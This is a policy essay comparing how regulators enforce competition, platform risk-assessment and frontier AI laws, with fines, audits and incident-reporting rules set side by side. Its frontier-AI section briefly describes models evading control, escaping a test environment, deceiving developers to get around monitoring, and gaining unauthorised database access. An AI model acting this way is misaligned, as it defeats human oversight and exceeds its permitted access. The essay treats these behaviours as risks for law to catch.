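Google's three biggest competition fines in Europe total about 9.5 billion euros. In 2017 the Commission fined it 2.42 billion for putting its own price-comparison service at the top of search results and pushing rival services down. It gave Google 90 days to treat rivals equally or face periodic penalties. Google responded by auctioning the advertising boxes at the top of the page, with its own service bidding against rivals. But a click on one of these boxes usually takes the shopper to a merchant's website,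 not to the comparison service that won the box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. Earlier that year the Commission had opened a new investigation, under the Digital Markets Act, into whether Google still favoured its own services in search. That investigation was still open in April 2026, almost nine years after the fine.

The Android decision of 2018 is a better test of fines because economists have measured what followed. The Commission fined Google 4.34 billion euros, which a court later reduced to about 4.1 billion, mainly for making phone manufacturers install Google Search and its Chrome browser if they wanted the Play Store. Google separated the products and began charging manufacturers in Europe for apps it had given away. It also added a screen on which people setting up a new phone choose a search engine. At first Google auctioned places on that screen to rival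 search engines, but it made them free in 2021.

In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, the economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo compared Europe's search engine choice screen with similar remedies in Russia and Turkey. They estimate that Google's share of mobile searches fell by less than one percentage point in Europe and by more than ten in the other two countries. Russia had fined Google less than 8 million dollars, several hundred times less than the European fine. But Russia's settlement with Google also offered the choice to people who already owned a phone, whereas the European screen appeared only on new phones.

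The comparison between Russia and Europe suggests that results depend less on the fine than on whom the remedy reaches and whether a credible competitor exists. It doesn't show that Russia regulates better. Yandex, a Russian search engine, was already popular there, while Europeans had no rival of similar strength to switch to, and many of them may prefer Google.

The Commission fined Google another €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own exchange in the market for publishers' advertising space. It had indicated that Google might have to sell part of the business. In November Google offered to change how its tools work but refused to sell anything. Apple had similarly changed its app store's rules while protecting the revenue it earned from the store.

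### Costly change or better drafting

Large penalties brought some costly changes. Apple now takes less from European developers than it did in 2023, including those who use its own payment system, and it would not have done that voluntarily. The Dutch and Korean terms of 2022 are more like a formal change, because developers got a new option but its price made it pointless to use.

Gatekeepers must file an annual report on how they comply with the Digital Markets Act. Apple's grew from 12 pages in 2024 to 240 and then 299, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports*. The article interprets the longer reports as a sign that the companies are reluctant to change their business models. Length alone proves little, since the Commission had reason to want more than 12 pages, but Apple's report grew fastest in the year that ended with a finding that the company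 was breaking the law.

Deterrence theorists can object that no regulator has tried a fine anywhere near the maximum, so these cases don't show whether one would work. The Commission fined Apple about 1.5% of the maximum. The full 39 billion dollars might have ended the dispute within a month, but it might also have started a trade war. American officials have treated European fines on American companies as a trade matter, and Nam reports the same worry about the much smaller Korean fines.

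Concessions were bigger mostly where someone had dealt with what the company could charge. Orders to "allow" other payment methods left Apple free to charge for them, and it set rates that made the permission worthless. Regulators have good reason to avoid setting prices, since they don't know what Apple's store is worth to a developer and could easily get it wrong. The Ninth Circuit has sent that problem back to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who must work out what a link to outside payment is worth if the Supreme Court allows it.

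## Whether platforms meet duties to assess and disclose their own risks

People outside Meta can't easily find out how many scam adverts appear on Facebook or whether the company's efforts to remove them work, whereas any app developer can look up the commission Apple charges. European lawmakers have responded by requiring the largest platforms to study the risks of their own services and publish the results. Frontier AI laws impose a similar duty on AI developers.

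A company can break a law on risk assessment and disclosure by failing to report, by reporting poorly, or by doing too little about a risk it has reported accurately. It matters which of these a penalty is for, because a company fined for an incomplete report can comply by completing it, without making its service any safer.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections or harm to children. The assessment must cover the design of the service, including the algorithms that choose what users see. Each company must also assess any new feature that could seriously affect these risks before launching it. It must then take reasonable,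 proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.

An independent auditor reviews each platform's compliance every year, but the platform commissions and pays the auditor, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out. Facebook had a similar arrangement with the assessor under its FTC order. Approved researchers can request internal data, and the European Commission can demand documents.

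The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and add periodic penalties if the platform ignores a decision. The Commission usually starts by requesting information. By January 2026 it had sent 58 formal requests, most often about risk assessments, and 15 investigations had followed, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

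### What reviewers found in the published assessments

The platforms published their first assessments in November 2024. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* concluded that the assessments largely neglected the role of platform design and were vague about the data and methods behind their conclusions.

Two campaign networks, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, checked whether the second set, published a year later, was better. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), they rated what five companies wrote about elections and public debate on a scale from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong).

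| Company | Analysis of its own design | Breadth of risks covered | Whether outsiders can judge its measures | Openness about staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above "limited", the middle of the scale, and the average was 2.3. Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although influencers play a larger part in politics on Instagram.

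The ratings are judgements by groups that want stricter enforcement, and they cover only one area of risk. But anyone can check the groups' main complaint that the reports list many measures without baseline figures or results, so readers can't tell whether a measure worked. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law read three years of assessments from five platforms and reached a similar conclusion in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026). The documents often ran to more than 100 pages, and the companies often gave no evidence for their claims.

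The assessments are also hard to compare. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Meta, TikTok, X and LinkedIn rated the severity of risks on five levels, Pinterest on four and Snapchat on three, while Google used no scale. Facebook rated the risk from child sexual abuse material at level 5 before its countermeasures and level 2 after them, and the risk from hate speech at 4 before and 2 after. Facebook itself chose the scale, set the starting levels and decided how far its measures had lowered them. The reductions may be real, but outsiders cannot confirm them from the published report.

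The EU's national regulators could have set a common standard through the European Board for Digital Services, but the board's first annual report listed the platforms' measures and expressly declined to judge them. The two campaign networks thought platforms might read this as "regulatory patience".

Supporters of guidance-first regulation can fairly reply that the platforms have had little guidance. KPMG similarly attributes auditors' many reservations about risk assessments to the broad wording of the duties. Websites fixed their cookie banners after regulators described an acceptable one, but regulators have not described an acceptable risk assessment in as much detail. The protection of children is a partial exception, because the Commission issued guidelines on it in July 2025.

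### What the auditors found

KPMG compared the 2025 audit reports of 23 platforms and search engines. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, and only Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat received a favourable one. Auditors gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations.

Platforms did much better on individual duties than overall. Auditors gave a positive opinion on 79% of individual duties, up from 72% a year earlier, and a negative opinion on 6%, down from 11%. So most platforms failed overall because of a small number of duties.

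Platforms did best on the duty to keep the documents behind their risk assessments, for which 87% of audit opinions were positive without reservations. Only 32% were for the assessments themselves, and 30% for the measures to reduce the risks. Auditors reached no conclusion about those measures in another 17% of cases. KPMG explains that open investigations prevented auditors from reaching conclusions on several social media platforms, so the platforms under the most suspicion can end up with the least informative audits. Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit report by December 2025.

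A clean audit did not reliably predict what the Commission would find. Stripchat was the only platform to receive a fully positive audit opinion, but in the first half of 2026 the Commission provisionally found it and three other pornography sites in breach. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports that the Commission objected to the sites' risk assessments and to age checks that relied on visitors declaring their own age. In 2025, X's auditor gave it no negative opinion on any duty, but in December the Commission fined X for breaching three. Stripchat can still contest the findings, and an audit covers only one year, so neither case proves that the auditor was wrong.

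Auditors also have a lot of discretion over what they look at. They can sample posts before or after a platform's moderators act, and a sample taken afterwards leaves out everything the moderators have deleted. Posts also disappear over time. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month for the first 18 months. At that rate, an auditor who samples posts from a year ago will miss about a fifth of them.

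### When companies report too little

Germany imposed a narrower reporting duty before the EU did. From January 2018 its network enforcement law gave social networks 24 hours to act on complaints about illegal posts, or a week in complex cases. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months on how they handled them.

Facebook received 1,704 complaints in the first half of 2018, according to the Washington Examiner's *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million for violation of hate speech law*, and reported 1,048 for the second half. Twitter and YouTube each reported well over 250,000 for the year, at least 90 times Facebook's total. Business Recorder explained that Facebook's figures were low because it counted only complaints made through its harder-to-find complaints procedure.

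In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook 2 million euros for the first of these reports (Drabiniok 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). Facebook insisted that its reports were lawful. The fine was less than an hour of its 2018 profit. It punished only poor reporting, not slow removal of illegal posts, though an accurate count would have helped show whether Facebook was removing them quickly enough.

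Complaint forms were still hard to find after the German fine. In November 2026, more than seven years later, the European Commission accepted promises from Meta to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. The promises involve changing the product, which the fine did not require.

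Some companies have failed to answer a regulator's questions. In October 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner fined X 610,500 Australian dollars for failing to answer questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. X had left some answers blank. It did not pay, and argued that it was not bound by a notice addressed to Twitter, the company it had absorbed. The Federal Court rejected that argument in 2024, and X lost an appeal in 2025.

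Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 18 million pounds or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The communications regulator, Ofcom, began in October 2025 by fining 4chan 20,000 pounds. 4chan, an American message board, had ignored requests for its risk assessment and revenue figures. It refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A website with no staff or assets in Britain has little reason to fear a British fine of any size, although Ofcom can ask a court to block access to it.

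Another early British case shows why a company might not answer a regulator's questions. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, 1 million pounds for inadequate age checks and 50,000 pounds for not answering questions. If the fine for not answering is a twentieth of the fine for the breach that the answers would reveal, a company that expects to hide the breach has a financial reason to refuse. A regulator can remove this incentive by raising the fine for not answering to match the fine for the breach, or by finding the evidence some other way.

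### Advertising registers and TikTok Lite

The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable register of their adverts, so that outsiders can look for scams and covert political campaigns. The Commission found fault with the registers of both X and TikTok. On 5 December 2025, it closed the TikTok case without a fine after accepting commitments to publish fuller and more up-to-date information. The same day, it fined X 120 million euros, the first fine under the act.

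According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X broke three transparency duties. Its register was incomplete and unreliable, it blocked researchers from data they were entitled to see, and it sold a blue checkmark that misled users about who was behind an account, a fault in the product. The fine did not concern how much illegal content X carried. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the amount was lower than expected and that the Commission had not based it on the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies.

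X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the register and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's proposed measures in July 2026 (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)). X was also challenging the fine in court, and by September it had the American government's backing, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). X therefore contested the fine but complied, at least on paper, with the order that came with it, and researchers will have to test whether the data is now available.

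X and TikTok both promised to disclose more, so the fine made little visible difference to what they agreed to. Audits also point to improvement before the Commission had fined anyone under the act. KPMG reports that negative opinions on advertising registers fell from roughly 63% to 19% between the 2024 and 2025 reports. The open investigations may have helped, and a register is cheaper to fix than the advertising business it describes.

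TikTok also made a larger concession without a fine. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app that rewarded users in France and Spain with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The company had not assessed the risks first. The Commission opened a case and said it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back to the EU.

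Here a failure to report led TikTok to withdraw the product. The Commission could quickly prove that the assessment was missing, and could threaten an immediate ban while the feature was new and earned TikTok little. By 2026 the Commission was objecting to features at the core of TikTok's business, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations. It issued preliminary findings on these early in the year, and in November it announced that it had again provisionally found TikTok in breach of the act (European Commission, 2026). TikTok has not so far retreated on its core features as quickly as it did on Lite.

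### Poor assessments and risks that did not fall

In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu 200 million euros for an inadequate risk assessment, the largest DSA fine up to that point, as Slaughter and May noted. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping in its 2024 assessment and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also failed to properly examine whether recommendations and paid influencers were spreading them.

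The Commission showed this with evidence from outside the company. An independent testing organisation bought goods on Temu and found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and that many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child. Customs and product safety authorities supplied further data, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

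The Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists its five measures. Temu will analyse the risks specific to its platform, use reliable metrics, assess the limits of its moderation, study its recommendations and examine how sellers manipulate its features. All five are ways of studying the problem, and none directly removes unsafe chargers from the site. The Commission had penalised Temu for its risk assessment, so it could only order a better one.

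Three weeks later, the Commission provisionally found that Temu had not done enough to reduce the risk, a finding that could lead to a second penalty. It cited weak product checks and moderation, and ineffective sanctions on sellers (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Rijo (2026) explains in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* that Temu sanctioned individual shops, so a trader with several could keep selling, and that it often did not check product test reports.

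Meta did identify the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram in each of its first four annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). In December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced this risk. Millions of scam adverts had been seen billions of times in the EU. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities, among other measures, which could reduce its advertising income. Meta can still respond before any decision.

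The cases show which failure each decision reached.

| Case | What went wrong | What the decision reached |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany, 2019 | Complaint count too low | Poor reporting: 2 million euros |
| X, Australia, 2023 | Unanswered questions | Failure to report: 610,500 Australian dollars |
| TikTok Lite, EU, 2024 | Launch without a risk assessment | The risk itself: TikTok withdrew the programme, no fine |
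| 4chan, Britain, 2025 | Ignored requests for documents | Failure to report: 20,000 pounds |
| AVS Group, Britain, 2025 | Weak age checks, unanswered questions | Failure to reduce the risk: 1 million pounds; failure to report: 50,000 pounds |
| TikTok adverts, EU, 2025 | Incomplete register | Poor reporting: commitments, no fine |
| X, EU, 2025 | Incomplete register, blocked researchers, misleading checkmark | Failures of disclosure and one product feature: 120 million euros |
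| Temu, EU, May 2026 | Generic risk assessment | Poor reporting: 200 million euros |
| Temu, EU, November 2026 | Weak controls on illegal products | Failure to reduce the risk: preliminary finding |
| Meta scam adverts, EU, December 2026 | Poor assessment, risk largely unchanged for four years | Poor reporting and failure to reduce the risk: preliminary finding |

### Evidence for later cases, or paperwork

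Supporters of disclosure duties argue that the documents give regulators something to enforce against later. For example, Watolla found that Meta had added its own category of "Deceptive and Misleading" risks to those the law lists. After four years of naming the danger in writing, Meta can hardly claim that it didn't know. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Germany's Federal Office of Justice also used the networks' published reports, together with users' complaints and its own inquiries, when it opened 31 sets of proceedings.

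Critics answer that the duties reward firms for producing documents. The two campaign networks warned that the reporting "risks becoming a compliance ritual", and they found little change in substance when they compared two rounds. Slow enforcement also supports the critics' case. The Commission opened its case on Meta's adverts in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. It took 19 months to fine Temu over a document, and shoppers could still buy the toys during that time.

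A candid risk assessment can be used against the company that wrote it, so every platform's lawyers have a reason to keep the next one vague. The Temu fine weakens that incentive by penalizing vagueness too. But the Commission could prove that Temu had understated the risk only because someone had bought and tested the chargers. Where nobody can run such a test, a vague report is safer for the company.

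The evidence supports disclosure duties mainly where outsiders can check what a company reports. Shopping tests can do this for a marketplace. For a social network, the nearest equivalent is researchers' access to data, and X ended free access to its data in 2023. Without such access, regulators and the public depend on what the company says about itself, so the part of X's fine that concerns researchers is more important than its size suggests.

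Temu's next risk assessment will be an early test of whether a penalty for poor reporting improves the report that follows. The company has until about the end of February 2027 to deliver the assessment, which will cover the six months to 30 November 2026. The Commission can compare it with what its own shoppers found.

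## What frontier AI laws require and threaten

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to study the dangers of their own models and publish some of what they find, much as the DSA requires platforms to do for their services. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two start in January 2027. All three cover "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train. The EU and South Korea regulate the same companies through broader AI laws.

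### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need just over three years to do this. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

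A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, when it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months it must also send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally, including those it has not released to the public.

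The developer decides what to promise in its framework. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "light-touch approach" that did not prescribe any particular standards. But a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so its lawyers have a reason to promise little. The developer can also weaken a promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Facebook's privacy programme under the 2012 FTC order had the same flaw, because the company wrote the rules it had to follow. California's frameworks are at least public, so journalists and rivals can see when a developer lowers its standards.

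The act protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, and sue if the company retaliates. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

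Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A developer can face them for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework. The act sets no fine for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although they must also report incidents. It gives officials no power to test a model or inspect a developer's systems.

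### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. California and New York define the term in the same words, and it covers four kinds of event. The examples in the last column show how narrow each kind is.

| Kind of incident | What it must involve | What would fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Death or bodily injury | Spies copy the weights and nobody is hurt |
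| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over 1 billion dollars of damage to property. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control | A model's cyberattack does 900 million dollars of damage and injures nobody |
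| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | A model escapes its test environment and enters another company's systems, without injuring anybody |
| Deception of the developer | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | A model hides its actions from monitors during a test of whether it would |

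Most of these incidents become reportable only after people have been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. Deception can be reportable earlier, but the developer has to judge whether it showed a "materially increased" risk, and its staff may honestly disagree. A drop in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The definition leaves out events that safety researchers would want to know about. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an intrusion need not be reported unless it hurts someone, amounts to a catastrophe or involves certain kinds of deception. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would be broader. Three of its four triggers, including any loss of control of a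 model, require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

One reason for a high reporting threshold is that an emergency office would struggle to find the serious reports if it received one for every odd test result. But a regulator learns more from near misses than from disasters, because it can still act before serious harm occurs.

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must write a yearly summary without names. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same Cal OES portal.

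### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's law. It uses the same thresholds and requires frameworks to cover almost the same topics, but applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the act has no whistleblower protections for employees.

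New York is stricter on other points. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its internal conclusion. California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, while New York requires a report every three months unless its regulator agrees to another schedule. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum fine of 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one.

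The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. No large developer may build or run a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office. This resembles the kind of market-access condition that worked on OpenAI in Italy, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it doesn't tell the office whether the model is safe.

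Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It has the same 72-hour deadline and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the same maximum fines as New York's law. The Illinois law goes further by requiring developers with over $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. The state can also publish a list of large developers that comply, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

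Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer hires the auditor, as under the DSA, and much of what the auditor checks is compliance with a framework the developer wrote. Law firms disagree about how much of the audit outsiders will see. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) states that the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes only a published "high-level summary", with the state receiving the report on request.

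### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission of them, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential whistleblower tool that staff can use to report violations, and a panel of 60 independent experts that advises the regulators.

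Until August 2026 the Commission's AI Office could not compel a provider to do anything. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Its access for evaluations can extend to source code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The acts in California and New York contain nothing comparable. The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is greater.

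The AI Office still starts with dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* told providers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". During the grace year, the office received information from providers and held technical talks with them, so it began the enforcement period knowing something about who was complying. Most providers of the most advanced models had signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties. Meta had not, and Christoph expects companies outside the code to face more requests for information.

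If a provider offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation. He also worries about staffing, because the unit that oversees the most advanced models is small, and he cites a report that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. But the Commission enforces these rules itself, so a developer can't steer its case to a slow national authority, as happened under the GDPR.

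### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026. Anyone offering generative AI products to Korean users must tell them that the products use generative AI and label the output. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as healthcare, hiring and transport. Separate safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. Their developers must manage risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the science ministry.

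According to the law firm Cooley, a company can be fined up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars) for not telling users about AI, not appointing a local representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Neglecting the safety duties for the largest models is not on Cooley's list, so the ministry would apparently have to issue an order first and fine the developer for ignoring it. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, but Cooley mentions no heavier penalty for disobeying, whereas the Dutch competition authority could charge Apple 5 million euros a week.

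The maximum fine for refusing an inspection is also 30 million won. A developer with something serious to hide would readily pay that if money were its only concern.

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* is the best-known criticism of the law. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, wrote it after the ministry published draft detailed rules in September 2025. He argued that the government had delayed enforcement and then narrowed the law's scope. Officials themselves described the grace period's effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", declined to add to the list of high-risk uses, and set a computing threshold ten times the EU's. Min expected real oversight to come from the country's privacy regulator instead, and that prediction has looked better since September 2026 because of the privacy law's 10% maximum fine.

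He was probably wrong that very few models would ever reach the threshold, because it is fixed while developers keep training models with more computing power. California and New York use the same figure, and California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update it.

The grace period of at least a year was also shorter than the several years Min had expected. The ministry's help desk began advising companies on the day the law took effect, and its staff include experts from the country's AI Safety Institute, according to MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026).

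Companies needed the advice. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. By late September the help desk had received 461 online questions, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact, according to 조 (2026) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* ("Gaps in interpretation across the AI Basic Act").

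Guidance can create new confusion. The ministry's guidelines let a company mark AI output invisibly, in data that only machines read, but the company must then also tell users at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the material. Companies say this makes the invisible option almost useless. Lawmakers are considering a bill to divide the labelling duty between model developers and the companies that use the models. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants "significant impact" defined in binding law instead of ministry notices.

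The newspaper Edaily reviewed the act's first six months in July, in *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) ("Half a year of the AI Basic Act"). Amendments that had just taken effect asked public bodies to consider AI products first and supported people who have trouble using AI, but industry was still unsure what counted as high-impact. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, made a similar complaint in November, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"). He thinks it is unclear who owes which duties, and that victims lack a procedure for getting redress when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

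The first year produced very little evidence about compliance because most investigations were on hold. The help desk's figures cover what companies found confusing but not what they did. The EU's AI Office also fined nobody for a year, but it spent that year examining what developers were doing.

Other Korean laws may matter more to a company's lawyers than the AI act. Lee cites Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The AI act would require only a label on those images, with a fine of up to 30 million won for leaving it off. Under a separate law, people who make sexual deepfakes for distribution face up to five years in prison. In November Edaily's *"AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다"…집단소송 대비해야* (2026) ("In an AI accident, the 30 million won fine is not the problem") advised companies to worry instead about damages and class actions after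 an accident involving high-impact AI.

The year without fines ends on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Lee recommends phased enforcement with higher penalties instead of an extension.

### The five laws compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers; audits need revenue above $500 million | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Companies offering AI to Korean users; safety duties from 10²⁶ operations |
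| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports in 72 hours, registration | As in New York, plus yearly outside audits | Documentation; assessing and reducing systemic risks | Notices and labels; risk management for the largest models |
| Start and grace period | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; no fines until August 2026 | January 2026; no fines for at least a year, except after grave harm |
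| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is greater | 30 million won |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | Attorney general | The Commission's AI Office | Science ministry |
| What officials can examine | What developers file or publish, and whistleblowers' reports | What developers file or publish | The same, plus audit reports | Documents, the model itself and its source code | Companies' operations, through inspections that are mostly on hold |

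### The fines against a month's head start

A developer with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars takes in enough to cover California's maximum fine of 1 million dollars in about 26 minutes, and the EU's maximum in 11 days. Even a company with annual revenue of 500 million dollars, the smallest that California can fine, takes in 1 million dollars in under 18 hours.

However, as the earlier sections argued, the fine should be compared with the gain from the breach. The developer might be tempted, for example, to skip safety tests promised in the framework so that it can release a model a month sooner. Its revenue is about 1.67 billion dollars a month, so if the new model raises revenue by 10%, releasing it a month early is worth about 167 million dollars. The last column of the table gives the revenue increase at which a month's head start is worth as much as the maximum fine.

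| Maximum fine | Amount for this developer | Time taken to earn it | Break-even increase in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $20,000 | 32 seconds | 0.001% |
| California; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | 0.06% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 79 minutes | 0.18% |
| EU | $600 million | 11 days | 36% |

Almost any worthwhile new model would raise revenue by more than 0.18%, so the Korean and American fines can't deter a developer that cares only about money. Even if running the model consumes half of the extra income, the month's profit from it is still 83 times California's maximum fine. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, but would need dozens for the fines to match that profit.

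The expected EU fine would exceed the gain if the developer saw more than a 28% chance of paying the maximum immediately. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. The Commission fined Apple about 1.5% of the Digital Markets Act maximum, and the same share here would be 9 million dollars. The AI Office's power to restrict a model may worry a developer more. If Europe supplied a fifth of this company's revenue, losing that market would cost it over 330 million dollars a month.

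But a small fine can still enforce a duty that costs little to meet. Writing a model report or filing an incident form takes a few people a few days or weeks, which costs far less than $1 million. A developer that cares only about money would therefore publish the documents California requires, but would break a promise to delay a release.

### Laws meant to produce information

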